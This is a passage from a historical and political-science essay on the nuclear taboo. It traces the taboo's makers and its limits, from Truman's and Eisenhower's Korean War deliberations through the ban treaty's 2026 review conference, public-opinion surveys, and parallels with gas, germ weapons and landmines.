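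The court answered in July 1996 that use would "generally" be unlawful but might not be when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the judges who voted against, from Guyana, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka, thought the court should have found nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. All the judges agreed that Article VI obliges states to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion.

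The court also considered resolution 1653 and the Assembly's later resolutions against use. It accepted them as a sign of "deep concern", but not as proof of a legal rule, because so many states had voted against them or abstained. The most serious objection to the case for non-nuclear states is that the nuclear powers and their allies helped to prevent the prohibition from becoming customary law by voting against these resolutions. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The court's opinion was only advisory, and the nuclear powers went on planning for nuclear use in self-defence.

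In 2017, non-nuclear states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear powers' agreement. Its prohibitions include developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. The treaty has 75 members and 26 further signatories, together more than half of the world's countries. Its membership has passed one-third of all states, the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly. But the treaty binds only its members, and none of the nuclear-armed states, whose restraint matters most, has joined.

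The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Contributions will be voluntary. nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) reports that members also adopted a plan to recruit more countries.

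The members challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" in the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). This challenge goes well beyond the taboo, which allows retaliation. It also makes the treaty harder for America's allies to join, because they rely on American nuclear threats for protection. Japan, which voted for resolution 1653, has still not joined. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, the campaigner Kawasaki (2026) describes a debate there about whether to let American nuclear weapons into the country.

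### India's bomb and Russia's threats

China, India and Pakistan, three of the 29 governments at Bandung, later built nuclear weapons. India's decision did the most damage to the campaign's credibility, because Nehru had been one of its leaders. India exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974 and openly tested weapons in 1998. It never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory for exempting five states. The anti-colonial argument could support this position as easily as it supported disarmament, because a government that objects mainly to a few powers having the bomb, rather than to the bomb itself, can remove the grievance by building its own.

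India clearly abandoned what it had said at Bandung about producing nuclear weapons. Its position on using them changed less. After its 1998 tests it promised not to use them first, though it later made an exception for responding to biological and chemical attacks. South Africa moved in the opposite direction. Its white-minority government voted against resolution 1653 and secretly built a few bombs, then dismantled them before majority rule. In 2026 a South African ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, presided over the ban treaty's review conference.

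Russia's war in Ukraine tested whether these states would defend the norm against a government many of them did not want to offend. Vladimir Putin raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces in February 2022, days after the invasion began. On 2 March the General Assembly condemned the invasion and the nuclear alert in a resolution that passed by 141 votes to 5, with India and South Africa among the 35 states that abstained. Of the twelve states that had sponsored resolution 1653, seven voted in favour, two abstained and three did not vote. That June the ban treaty's members condemned "any and all nuclear threats" without naming Russia. Hennaoui takes the omission as a sign of how much power the nuclear states still have.

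These votes were about the whole war, so a state could abstain because of trade or arms supplies without condoning nuclear threats. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies, meeting under Indonesia's chairmanship, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". India, South Africa and even Russia accepted that wording. Postcolonial governments were still willing to state the rule, but many would not criticize Russia, which was challenging it. Ten of them had done much the same in 1961, when they condemned the use of nuclear weapons in general but abstained on French tests in Africa. A norm works partly because people expect disapproval if they break it, so a government making nuclear threats has less to fear when critics will not name it.

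## Whether the norm restrained anyone

Even if scientists, presidents, propagandists and non-nuclear states all helped to spread the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, that belief may not have stopped anyone from using them. Governments could have held back out of fear, military calculation or habit. The Korean War is a good test because American leaders seriously considered using the bomb there and left records of their private discussions. Researchers have since tried another approach, asking ordinary people when they would support a nuclear attack.

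### Explanations that need no norm-maker

Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for non-use, works well for the two superpowers after the late 1950s, when American cities were becoming vulnerable to Soviet attack. But Tannenwald points out that nuclear-armed states have also held back against enemies who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands.

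Some non-nuclear states may even have counted on this restraint. The political scientist T. V. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, lists attacks that such states made on nuclear-armed ones, including China's intervention in Korea and the Egyptian and Syrian offensives against Israel. A defender of deterrence can reply that fear could explain the restraint even if nobody thought the bomb immoral, because the victim of a nuclear attack might have a nuclear-armed ally, or because a state that used the bomb once could expect others to use it later.

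The bomb may also have been poorly suited to the wars that nuclear-armed states fought, though this is more convincing for some wars than for others. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson on national security, thought small nuclear weapons could have destroyed North Vietnam's ports, bridges and airfields, "quite possibly with human losses lower" than those of the actual war. He also recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use them.

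Luck must account for part of the record of nuclear non-use. In a 2015 essay on the taboo, Burr and Kimball describe how Soviet leaders interpreted a NATO exercise in November 1983 as a sign of a coming nuclear attack and readied their own forces. A norm against deliberate first use gives little protection against a mistake like that. Luck is a weaker explanation for non-use in wars where leaders had months to decide.

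Thomas Schelling's explanation of nuclear non-use does not depend on moral belief. Enemies who want to keep a war limited need a stopping point that both can recognize without negotiating it. "No nuclear weapons" is such a point, whereas a rule allowing only small ones would leave each side to decide what counts as small. Such a boundary is a convention, like driving on one side of the road, and every year of non-use makes it more conspicuous. Dulles called the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false, but Schelling answered that it was real because people believed in it.

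Paul later described non-use as a tradition, the weaker kind of restraint that Pauly found in Nitze. In this view, states keep the tradition partly to protect their reputations, because a government that used the bomb against a weaker enemy would look brutal and reckless and would lose friends it needed. Such a tradition can grow without a norm entrepreneur, but nuclear attacks can damage a state's reputation only if somebody already finds them objectionable.

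### What leaders should have said about Korea

Each explanation implies that American leaders would have discussed different things in private. If fear of retaliation stopped them, they should have talked about Soviet bombers and a wider war. If they held back because the bomb was useless, they should have talked about targets, costs and the number of bombs available. If a convention restrained them, they should have worried about ending the non-use that had lasted since 1945 and encouraging others to use the bomb too. If it was luck, the records should show a government preparing to use the bomb until an unrelated event made it unnecessary.

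Tannenwald looks for a norm's influence in what she calls "taboo talk". In such talk, leaders may say that a nuclear attack would simply be wrong, or they may count other people's moral objections as a disadvantage of attacking. The most credible witnesses are leaders who resented those objections, since they had no reason to invent them.

Talk of "world opinion" is harder to classify, because a leader protecting the country's reputation and a leader constrained by a norm would both use the phrase. The answer depends on why the world would object. If foreigners feared only that the war would spread to them, no norm is needed to explain the damage to America's reputation. But if they thought the bomb uniquely wicked, the damage came from a norm, even though American leaders were only weighing the consequences.

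### Truman's reasons

Early in the Korean War, the Truman administration's leaders worried that the Soviet Union might intervene, but they agreed that Moscow would not risk a global war yet. The Soviet Union could still do little to threaten the United States itself, so fear of nuclear retaliation was not the main obstacle to using nuclear weapons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military objections to using the bomb in Korea. They did not want to use up a small stockpile in Asia when they might need it in Europe, and they saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that the bomb might fail to decide the battle, which would make it less frightening elsewhere. At the end of November 1950, as Chinese troops entered the war in large numbers, they advised against using it except in the most compelling military circumstances. This time they cited world opinion as well as battlefield conditions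 and the risk of escalation.

Diplomats were more worried about how the world would react. In a November 1950 memo quoted by Burr and Kimball, the State Department adviser John Emmerson warned that an atomic attack on China would seriously damage America's "moral position" and cause revulsion throughout Asia. The department's Far East bureau advised that atomic bombing would affect opinion very differently from conventional bombing, even if the military results were identical. The bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Without a norm, it is very hard to explain why officials expected the same results to provoke a different reaction.

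Later that month Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was actively considering using the bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington for talks. American diplomats at the United Nations reported complaints that the United States was willing to use weapons of mass destruction "on Asians but not on Europeans".

Truman's reluctance is clearest in later recollections. Dean Rusk, then the State Department's senior official for the Far East, remembered a proposal to destroy a large dam on the Yalu River. The air force chief of staff had flown over it and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which left only a small scar. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would work, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later wrote that he could not bring himself to order "the slaughter of 25,000,000". Both men were speaking in hindsight.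 Although Truman was unwilling to use the bomb to win the war, he had not ruled it out in every circumstance. In April 1951 his administration gave General Ridgway authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

The military objections may not have been as independent of moral ones as they look. Officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find good targets in Korea, while officers who opposed it tended to find none. Few said that there were good targets but the United States should spare them. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told General MacArthur that there were many large targets, but that American forces were badly prepared to attack them. Hardly any troops had trained for nuclear warfare. An exercise that autumn confirmed that it was difficult to locate massed enemy soldiers in time to bomb them.

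Tannenwald suggests that Truman's distaste for the bomb slowed preparations for using it on the battlefield, and so contributed to the shortage of suitable targets. This is plausible, but the weapons were also new and scarce, and nobody knows how ready the army would have been under a more willing president. Two generals who had lobbied for an atomic attack, James Gavin and Kenneth Nichols, did blame other people's scruples. Gavin complained that there had been worthwhile targets in the summer of 1950 "if we had had the moral courage". But both men had lost the argument for an attack, and it was easy for them to blame that on timid superiors.

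### Eisenhower's reasons

Eisenhower is a better test, because several of Truman's reasons had weakened by 1953. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, smaller battlefield weapons were available, and the new president was not horrified by them. He told the National Security Council in May that the bomb was "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Seven times that spring, the council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea.

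The men in these discussions disliked the taboo but often acknowledged it. Dulles referred to "this moral problem" and complained of spending vast sums on "weapons we cannot use". Both he and Eisenhower seemed much more concerned about public and allied opinion than about Soviet retaliation, and they discussed whether the alliance could recover from an American nuclear attack. In August, shortly after the war ended, Admiral Radford also complained that the government was holding back because of public opinion. Eisenhower's tough talk about the bomb in these meetings was meant to persuade his own advisers, though such talk is sometimes explained as an attempt to frighten the enemy.

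Even so, the taboo did not stop the council from planning a nuclear attack. At the end of May 1953 it approved a contingency plan for a major assault on China if the peace talks broke down. According to General Lawton Collins, American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, then kill them with atomic weapons. The plan would have broken the older norm against gas to make the bomb more effective. It was due to take effect the following year, but within weeks China agreed to acceptable terms, and the two sides signed a truce a month later.

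Eisenhower and Dulles later claimed that secret nuclear threats had brought China to terms, but historians dispute this. If China settled for reasons of its own, non-use in 1953 owed a good deal to luck. Tannenwald accepts this and claims only that the norm prevented a casual resort to the bomb and so gave the war time to end some other way. The records support that claim, but they do not show that Eisenhower would have held back if the talks had failed. He wrote in his memoirs that no "world-wide gentleman's agreement" would have limited him.

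The records give less support to Schelling's account. Tannenwald finds little evidence that officials worried that using nuclear weapons would teach other countries to see them as usable. In 1953 there were less than eight years of non-use to protect, and only three countries had the bomb.

### Later crises

Soon afterwards, leaders began to talk about a line and a record of non-use. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, Eisenhower told the British foreign secretary that "you cross a completely different line" when you use nuclear weapons. In the 1964 election campaign, Lyndon Johnson reminded voters that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for "19 perilous years". A CIA study of Vietnam predicted "fundamental revulsion" if the United States broke a "20-year taboo". Counting the years fits Schelling's account of non-use as a convention, but the revulsion the CIA expected was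 moral, so the convention and the norm were probably strengthening each other by the 1960s.

In September 1969 Henry Kissinger's aides drew up a plan for escalating the war against North Vietnam that included proposals for nuclear strikes on two railway lines and three mountain passes. President Richard Nixon decided against escalating, partly because he feared the public reaction at home and abroad. He then put American nuclear forces on secret alert for 18 days, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into helping him, but this failed. Because he rejected the whole escalation, including its conventional parts, the episode does not show why he avoided nuclear weapons in particular.

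By the Gulf War of 1991, senior officials were calling nuclear weapons "taboo" and "unusable". But they won that war quickly with conventional weapons, so they would have had little reason to use nuclear weapons even without a taboo.

### Asking the public

Leaders may have held back because they expected voters to object. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested whether voters would, using a survey experiment. Similar groups of Americans read different versions of a story about an attack on the terrorist group al-Qaeda, which varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. Support for the nuclear option rose dramatically when it was better at destroying the target. Few respondents treated a nuclear attack as unthinkable, and those who still opposed it mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies.

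Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then tried to recreate the choice that Truman is often said to have faced in 1945. Their 2015 survey of a representative sample of Americans is described in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*. In the scenario, as reported by War on the Rocks, Iran had started a war that had already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could invade, losing about 20,000 more, or bomb an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians to end the war.

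Fifty-six per cent preferred the nuclear attack to the invasion. In another group, which read that conventional bombs would kill the same number of civilians, 67 per cent preferred the attack. Since the number of deaths was the same, the gap of 11 percentage points is a rough measure of aversion to nuclear weapons as such. That aversion is real but small, and most people in both groups were willing to kill a great many civilians. On a separate question, about whether people would support the nuclear attack if the president decided on it, about 60 per cent said they would at 100,000 deaths, and almost as many at two million, according to Sagan's figures in the Harvard Crimson (2017).

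Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear use. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran experiments in four countries and found Israelis the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with Americans and the French in between. In every country, a majority or nearly a majority would support nuclear use when it was more effective than the alternatives. Support fell as civilian deaths rose, which is more encouraging than Americans' answers about a hypothetical strike that would kill two million Iranians.

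Foreign Policy's *China’s Nuclear Taboo Isn’t as Strong as It Seems* reports new research that casts doubt on China as a possible exception. Scholars had reason to expect one, because they have often argued that China's Confucian traditions favour moderation in war. Russians gave a more restrained answer when Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked about a demonstration nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area, and would not support even that. Nobody would have died in the explosion, so the objection must have been to the weapon itself or to what might follow.

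The wording of a survey can also bring a norm to mind. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment, they added versions that tested what people knew about the laws of war or framed the question in moral terms. They concluded that norms against targeting civilians do significantly restrain American opinion. The two results are compatible if many people accept the norm but do not think of it until somebody mentions it. In a real crisis, the public would hear the norm mentioned alongside arguments for the attack.

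CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes Sagan and Valentino's most recent study, published in 2025, in which respondents read a case against nuclear use together with a case for it. Most arguments, including legal and moral ones, had little effect once people had heard the other side. The exception was the warning that an American attack would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. Ordinary Americans today therefore reason more like Schelling than as Tannenwald's account of a taboo would predict, and they give most weight to a worry that hardly appears in the records of 1953.

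### Why leaders may choose differently

Survey scenarios give respondents information that a president would not have, such as how many soldiers will die in an invasion and how the war will end if they choose the bomb. Truman's Joint Chiefs could not agree that the bomb would work against an army in Korea. Respondents also do not have to deal with allies or with an enemy who might do something unexpected. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes. They ran an experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election, so that respondents would judge a real candidate in a bitter campaign.

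Leaders also act on what they believe the public thinks, and they may be wrong. Schwartz (2024) notes that NSC-68, the 1950 strategy paper, predicted that most Americans would rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that many people in Western Europe would doubt it was just. People today may object less to other countries using nuclear weapons. Lawfare reports experiments in the United States and India in which between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear attacks even when a foreign country carried them out. Support was no lower for an attack by an ally or partner than for one by the respondents' own government. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to worry about immediate retaliation.

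Wargames give some idea of how people closer to power would behave. In Cold War games, American officials and experts played the government in simulated crises, arguing with colleagues while an opposing team responded. Pauly studied the records and found that the players worried about retaliation, but also about being seen as warmongers and fighting an immoral war. Nobody dies in a wargame or a survey, but the players had to defend their choices to one another and deal with the consequences in the game, which makes wargames more like a meeting of the National Security Council than surveys are.

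The surveys are still relevant. Dulles and Nixon did not need to share the taboo for it to restrain them, as long as they believed that voters shared it. A future president who had read the polls might conclude that voters would forgive a nuclear attack that saved American lives, and would then have one less reason to hold back.

### More than two kinds of reason

Much of the survey research is about whether restraint is "rational" or "normative", but each word covers reasons that can have opposite implications. One rational reason for restraint is the damage a nuclear war would do. If this is the main reason, less destructive weapons are dangerous because they make the damage bearable. Another is the credibility of threats to retaliate. An enemy may doubt that a president would destroy a city over a minor attack but believe the threat of a smaller reply. Less destructive weapons would then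 make war less likely.

Moral objections to nuclear weapons also differ in what they rule out. Someone who holds the taboo objects to any nuclear weapon, whatever its size, while someone who objects to killing civilians has much less reason to oppose a small bomb aimed at a ship or a remote missile silo. People also argue over which moral rule applies, and an official may appeal to one norm, such as self-defence, to get around another.

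New American weapons have made these distinctions important. Operators can set the B61-12 bomb's explosive yield between 0.3 and 50 kilotons, and its guided tail may bring it within five metres of its target. The warhead on a Minuteman III missile has a yield of about 300 kilotons and is much less accurate. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that destroying China's missile silos with Minutemen would kill three to four million people, and that more precise weapons might reduce the toll to as few as 700. These estimates assume remote targets and no escalation, and even an accurate nuclear weapon would kill indiscriminately if it exploded over a city.

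| Reason for restraint | Likely effect of small, accurate nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost of nuclear war | Use becomes more likely, because each attack does less damage and might provoke a milder reply |
| Credibility of threats | Use becomes less likely, because enemies take the threat of retaliation seriously |
| Taboo on nuclear weapons | Little changes, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear |
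| Protection of civilians | Use becomes easier to justify against isolated military targets |
| Argument over which norm applies | The effect depends on who wins the argument |

Dulles failed to win acceptance for clean, selective nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but his successors have better technology and a legal argument. *Creeds and Contestation* (Dill and Sagan 2025) traces how the United States moved from denying that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons to accepting that they do. As a result, American plans now take account of the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep civilian harm proportionate. But the government interprets those duties loosely enough to keep some legally doubtful targets. A norm that protects civilians can therefore restrain nuclear planners and also help them present some nuclear attacks as lawful.

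### The norm in 2026

Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine since 2022, but it has not used a nuclear weapon. Its restraint is consistent with nearly every explanation of non-use. A nuclear attack might have drawn in NATO, achieved little on a long front and angered China and India. Without Russian records like those of the US National Security Council, nobody can say how much the norm contributed.

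New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited how many strategic weapons each side could deploy but did not prohibit their use, so its end removed no rule about use. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, argues that restraint now depends more on informal norms, at a time when governments seem to be relying more on nuclear weapons. She suggests that the nuclear powers start by reissuing their past statements on the dangers of unrestrained competition. That would be easy, and its value would depend on whether they also changed their plans.

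American plans are moving towards more options for limited nuclear war. The Pentagon announced a review of nuclear strategy in March 2026, and two of the officials in charge previewed it in August. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), the review will recommend more such options, which probably means more types of short-range, low-yield weapons. A Senate committee has proposed authorizing new ones, and the navy already plans to field a nuclear-capable cruise missile by 2032.

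Supporters of these weapons say they will prevent nuclear use. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, said the aim was to raise the threshold at which an adversary would consider using a nuclear weapon in a regional war. Amato (2026) argues in *Not Imaginary* that there is a real gap in deterrence and that America needs low-yield weapons. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026) warns that the risk of a limited North Korean nuclear attack will probably grow over the coming decade.

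This argument is more cautious than Dulles's claim that atomic weapons would become conventional. Correll and his colleagues describe their weapons as a way to deter other countries' nuclear weapons, and they say that declared American policy on when to use nuclear weapons will not change. The norm still influences how officials justify nuclear weapons, even as they ask for more usable ones. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) asks whether the United States will come to depend more on threatening to start a nuclear war. In August, the officials gave little indication of whether the new weapons were for striking first or retaliating. In testimony that Klippenstein published in September in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, spoke of deterring or responding to "a nuclear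 contingency", which suggests retaliation but could also include a first strike.

Colby objected to the existing options because a president might refuse to use them. He said in August that large strategic strikes could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute, or "more plausibly" lead political leaders to say no. The options he wants would give a president fewer reasons to refuse. They would also fit public opinion in the surveys, where people in all four countries were more willing to support a nuclear attack when it worked better than the alternatives and killed fewer civilians.

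## Which makers the evidence favours: the order of events and other technologies

Dulles and Nixon felt restrained by a belief they did not share, so other people must have spread it first. The date when American leaders began to complain about it therefore limits who those people could have been.

On 7 October 1953 the National Security Council discussed whether the armed forces could count on using atomic weapons. Eisenhower wanted the Joint Chiefs to plan on them for a general war but not for "minor affairs". He said that nothing would upset the world so much as an announcement that the United States had decided to use them. According to the minutes, Dulles then repeated his "often-expressed view" that "we must manage to remove the taboo". He and Eisenhower had already agreed on this in March, so the taboo existed before then.

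It was probably not much older than five years. In September 1948, Allen (1948) had warned of the opposite problem in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, a comment on the strategy paper NSC-30. He wrote that American opinion "might force the use of atomic weapons" even on a reluctant president, because the public would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. Butterworth, commenting on the same paper in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, assumed that the United States would use atomic weapons in a major war, and wanted to choose the targets more by practical advantage than by humanitarian principle.

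By the end of 1950, however, officials were hearing alarm about the bomb. On 1 December, the day after Truman's remark about using it in Korea, Jamil Baroody, a Saudi delegate to the United Nations, approached Eleanor Roosevelt, a member of the American delegation. He said he was passing on the views of all the "little countries". Roosevelt's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his warning that Asians would see an atomic attack on China as "an action of the white race against the colored races". She replied that other weapons were terrible too, and that the decision would depend on the military situation, as it would for any weapon. Two days later a Canadian government memorandum, described in Canada Declassified's *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), contrasted the public's anxiety about the bomb with the view of military authorities that it was "just another weapon".

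The change may be smaller than it looks. Allen was predicting how Americans would behave in a major war, while Baroody was describing how Asians would react to an attack on other Asians. The Korean War may also have given people their first occasion to voice objections they had held since Hiroshima.

### Which accounts fit the dates

The mass protests against fallout began in 1954 and the Bandung conference met in 1955, so neither can have started the taboo. The timing is less damaging to the broader case for non-nuclear states as makers of the taboo, because Baroody was making the argument about race more than four years before Bandung, and State Department officials were already predicting revulsion in Asia. Governments outside the two blocs could influence American diplomacy before they had the votes to pass a resolution, though Baroody's appeal alone does not show that they changed a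 decision.

Soviet propaganda came early enough to have helped create the norm, and Dulles himself gave it credit. On 11 February 1953 Eisenhower suggested using small atomic weapons on the area around Kaesong, a sanctuary for the armistice talks that was now full of enemy troops. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that Dulles then spoke of the moral problem and of "Soviet success to date in setting atomic weapons apart from all other weapons". Dulles went further than Lewis Strauss, who said in 1957 only that the Soviets encouraged the view that atomic weapons were different.

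Dulles was speaking in secret, with no audience to impress, but he had a motive for believing that Soviet propaganda had created the distinction, because an American campaign might then remove it. The campaign he went on to lead failed, which suggests that the distinction also had other sources.

*The Charlotte News*, a North Carolina newspaper, named one of them in an editorial in December 1950. It saw no moral difference between the atomic bomb and other means of mass destruction, but thought that Russian propaganda and the negotiations to control the bomb had inevitably raised a moral question. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants did much to shape those negotiations. The negotiations failed, but by then the bomb had its own UN commission, which artillery never had. Scientists may therefore have helped to create the norm through a proposal that had a different purpose.

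Truman's restraint fits the dates best, since it began in August 1945. But the protesters of December 1950 were reacting to what Truman had just said, so they are unlikely to have learned their view of the bomb from him. His main contribution was to leave them a record of non-use to defend. If he had used the bomb again during the Berlin blockade or in the first months of the Korean War, Baroody could not have described its use against China as a shocking new step.

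Habit is a weaker candidate, because the record of non-use was still short in 1953. Fear of Soviet retaliation against America does not fit well either. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers began to matter only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared.

America's allies felt exposed sooner than America did. In December 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles met the British and French leaders in Bermuda and found them stubbornly opposed to any automatic use of atomic weapons. Churchill predicted a "world-wide revulsion" if the United States used them first, but he also said the British people feared Soviet retaliation against their cities. In a later talk, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he seemed less worried about the weapons' use than about any announcement of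 it. Allied objections thus combined morality, fear and concern for appearances, and Washington had to deal with them regardless of which motive was strongest.

### Starting a norm and entrenching it

The taboo of 1953 was weak. It did not stop the council from planning an atomic attack on China, and the campaign to have nuclear weapons treated as conventional ones was still to come. As late as 1955, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet" (quoted in Burr and Kimball, 2015, *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?*). The protesters did not start the taboo, but they may have saved it, because without the alarm over fallout Eisenhower and Dulles might have won the argument.

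Tannenwald gives four reasons why the taboo took hold in the 1960s and 1970s. The superpowers had reached a stalemate, non-aligned countries had gained a majority in the UN General Assembly, more people and agencies had a say in American nuclear policy, and senior officials under Kennedy and Johnson personally objected to the bomb. Americans' opinion of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed much more slowly, with approval falling from about 86 per cent in 1945 to just over half in 1994.

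The protest movement also revived when the line between nuclear and conventional weapons seemed threatened. In 1977–78 it opposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon that releases more radiation and less blast than other nuclear weapons. The political theorist Stanley Hoffmann observed that the neutron bomb met the traditional requirements for a just weapon, at least in principle. But its opponents feared that it would make nuclear war look acceptable, and President Carter did not put it into production. Tannenwald finds this hard to explain without a taboo, because the weapon was hardly more inhumane than the huge warheads the United States already had.

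The norm remained open to change after it was entrenched. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) criticize scholars for treating norms as fixed rules that people gradually absorb. In their view, the norm that prevails depends on who argues better and builds the larger coalition. If so, people who defend a norm decades later are also among its makers.

The most likely sequence is that Truman's restraint left room for a norm, and the disarmament talks and the Soviet campaign then gave it a simple rule. Asian and allied governments made Washington take that rule seriously by 1950. Protesters, postcolonial states and Kennedy's officials later stopped critics from winning the argument against it. The dates cannot show how much each mattered, because nearly all of them were active at the same time after 1954. Other technologies, where some of these makers were absent, give a rough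 idea of which ones are not necessary for a norm.

### Poison gas and biological weapons

People have condemned poison as a treacherous weapon since ancient times, but governments first tried to ban gas systematically in 1899, as the historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013). The ban was easy to agree on. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* explains that no army yet had gas as a standard weapon, so the delegates at The Hague did not think they were giving up anything important. Germany used chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and its enemies soon used gas too.

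Treaties signed at Versailles in 1919 and Washington in 1922 condemned gas again, but The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90* notes that by 1925 no agreement with universal reach had replaced the broken one of 1899. That year, at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States first proposed a ban on exports of gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them vulnerable to countries that had one, so the conference instead banned the use of gas, in the Geneva Protocol. Resistance then came mainly from within the United States, where the army's chemical branch, chemical manufacturers and veterans' groups lobbied against the Protocol. The Senate did not approve it for almost fifty years. Many other states joined but reserved the right to retaliate, so in practice it was a rule against first use, much like the nuclear taboo.

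The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Each side expected retaliation, and many officers disliked a weapon that was awkward to use and slowed their own troops. President Roosevelt called gas "terrible and inhumane" in 1943 and promised not to use it first. The restraint was largely limited to enemies who could retaliate with gas. Italy had already used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered people with it on an enormous scale in its death camps. The National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* suggests that heavy casualties in an invasion of Japan could have led American commanders to consider gas again.

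States have broken the Protocol several times since, most extensively when Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons in the 1980s. *Evolution of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons*, published by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, describes how other states renewed their commitment after each violation, and in 1993 they agreed to ban possession as well. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo could also survive a violation if other countries reacted strongly enough, but she considers it more fragile because a nuclear attack would be very public and the community of states is small and has few ways to contain the damage.

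The Protocol also banned the use of germs in war, but governments went on developing biological weapons, and Japan, which had not ratified it, used them in China. The American programme ended largely because a few experts had access to the president's staff. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the programme in 1963 while working for the government's arms control agency. An officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought their low cost made them unattractive, because a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help America's weaker enemies far more than it would help America.

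Meselson helped organize a petition that about 5,000 scientists signed, and later sent papers to Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. In 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the programme. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. But germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. On 25 November Nixon renounced them completely. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," he told his speechwriter William Safire. Public anger had helped too, especially after a nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968, but there was no mass movement against germ weapons like the one against fallout.

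Nixon's decision led to a 1972 treaty that banned developing or possessing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Meselson found this plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the investigation that traced the deaths to the plant. The rule against using biological weapons in war held far better than the rule against making them, which outsiders could not check.

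### Landmines

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines is the closest of these cases to the bottom-up account. Surgeons and aid workers had seen mines maim farmers and children years after wars ended. In 1992 six organizations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and the Red Cross soon supported a ban. They argued that mines harm soldiers and children alike and remain dangerous after a war ends. The Red Cross also commissioned a study by military experts, who found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war. This gave defence ministries a practical reason to support a ban.

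Official negotiations required consensus, so any major military power could block a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty. Norway, Austria, South Africa and other medium-sized countries helped draft it outside the official negotiations. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, but the others refused, and 122 states signed the treaty without the United States in December 1997.

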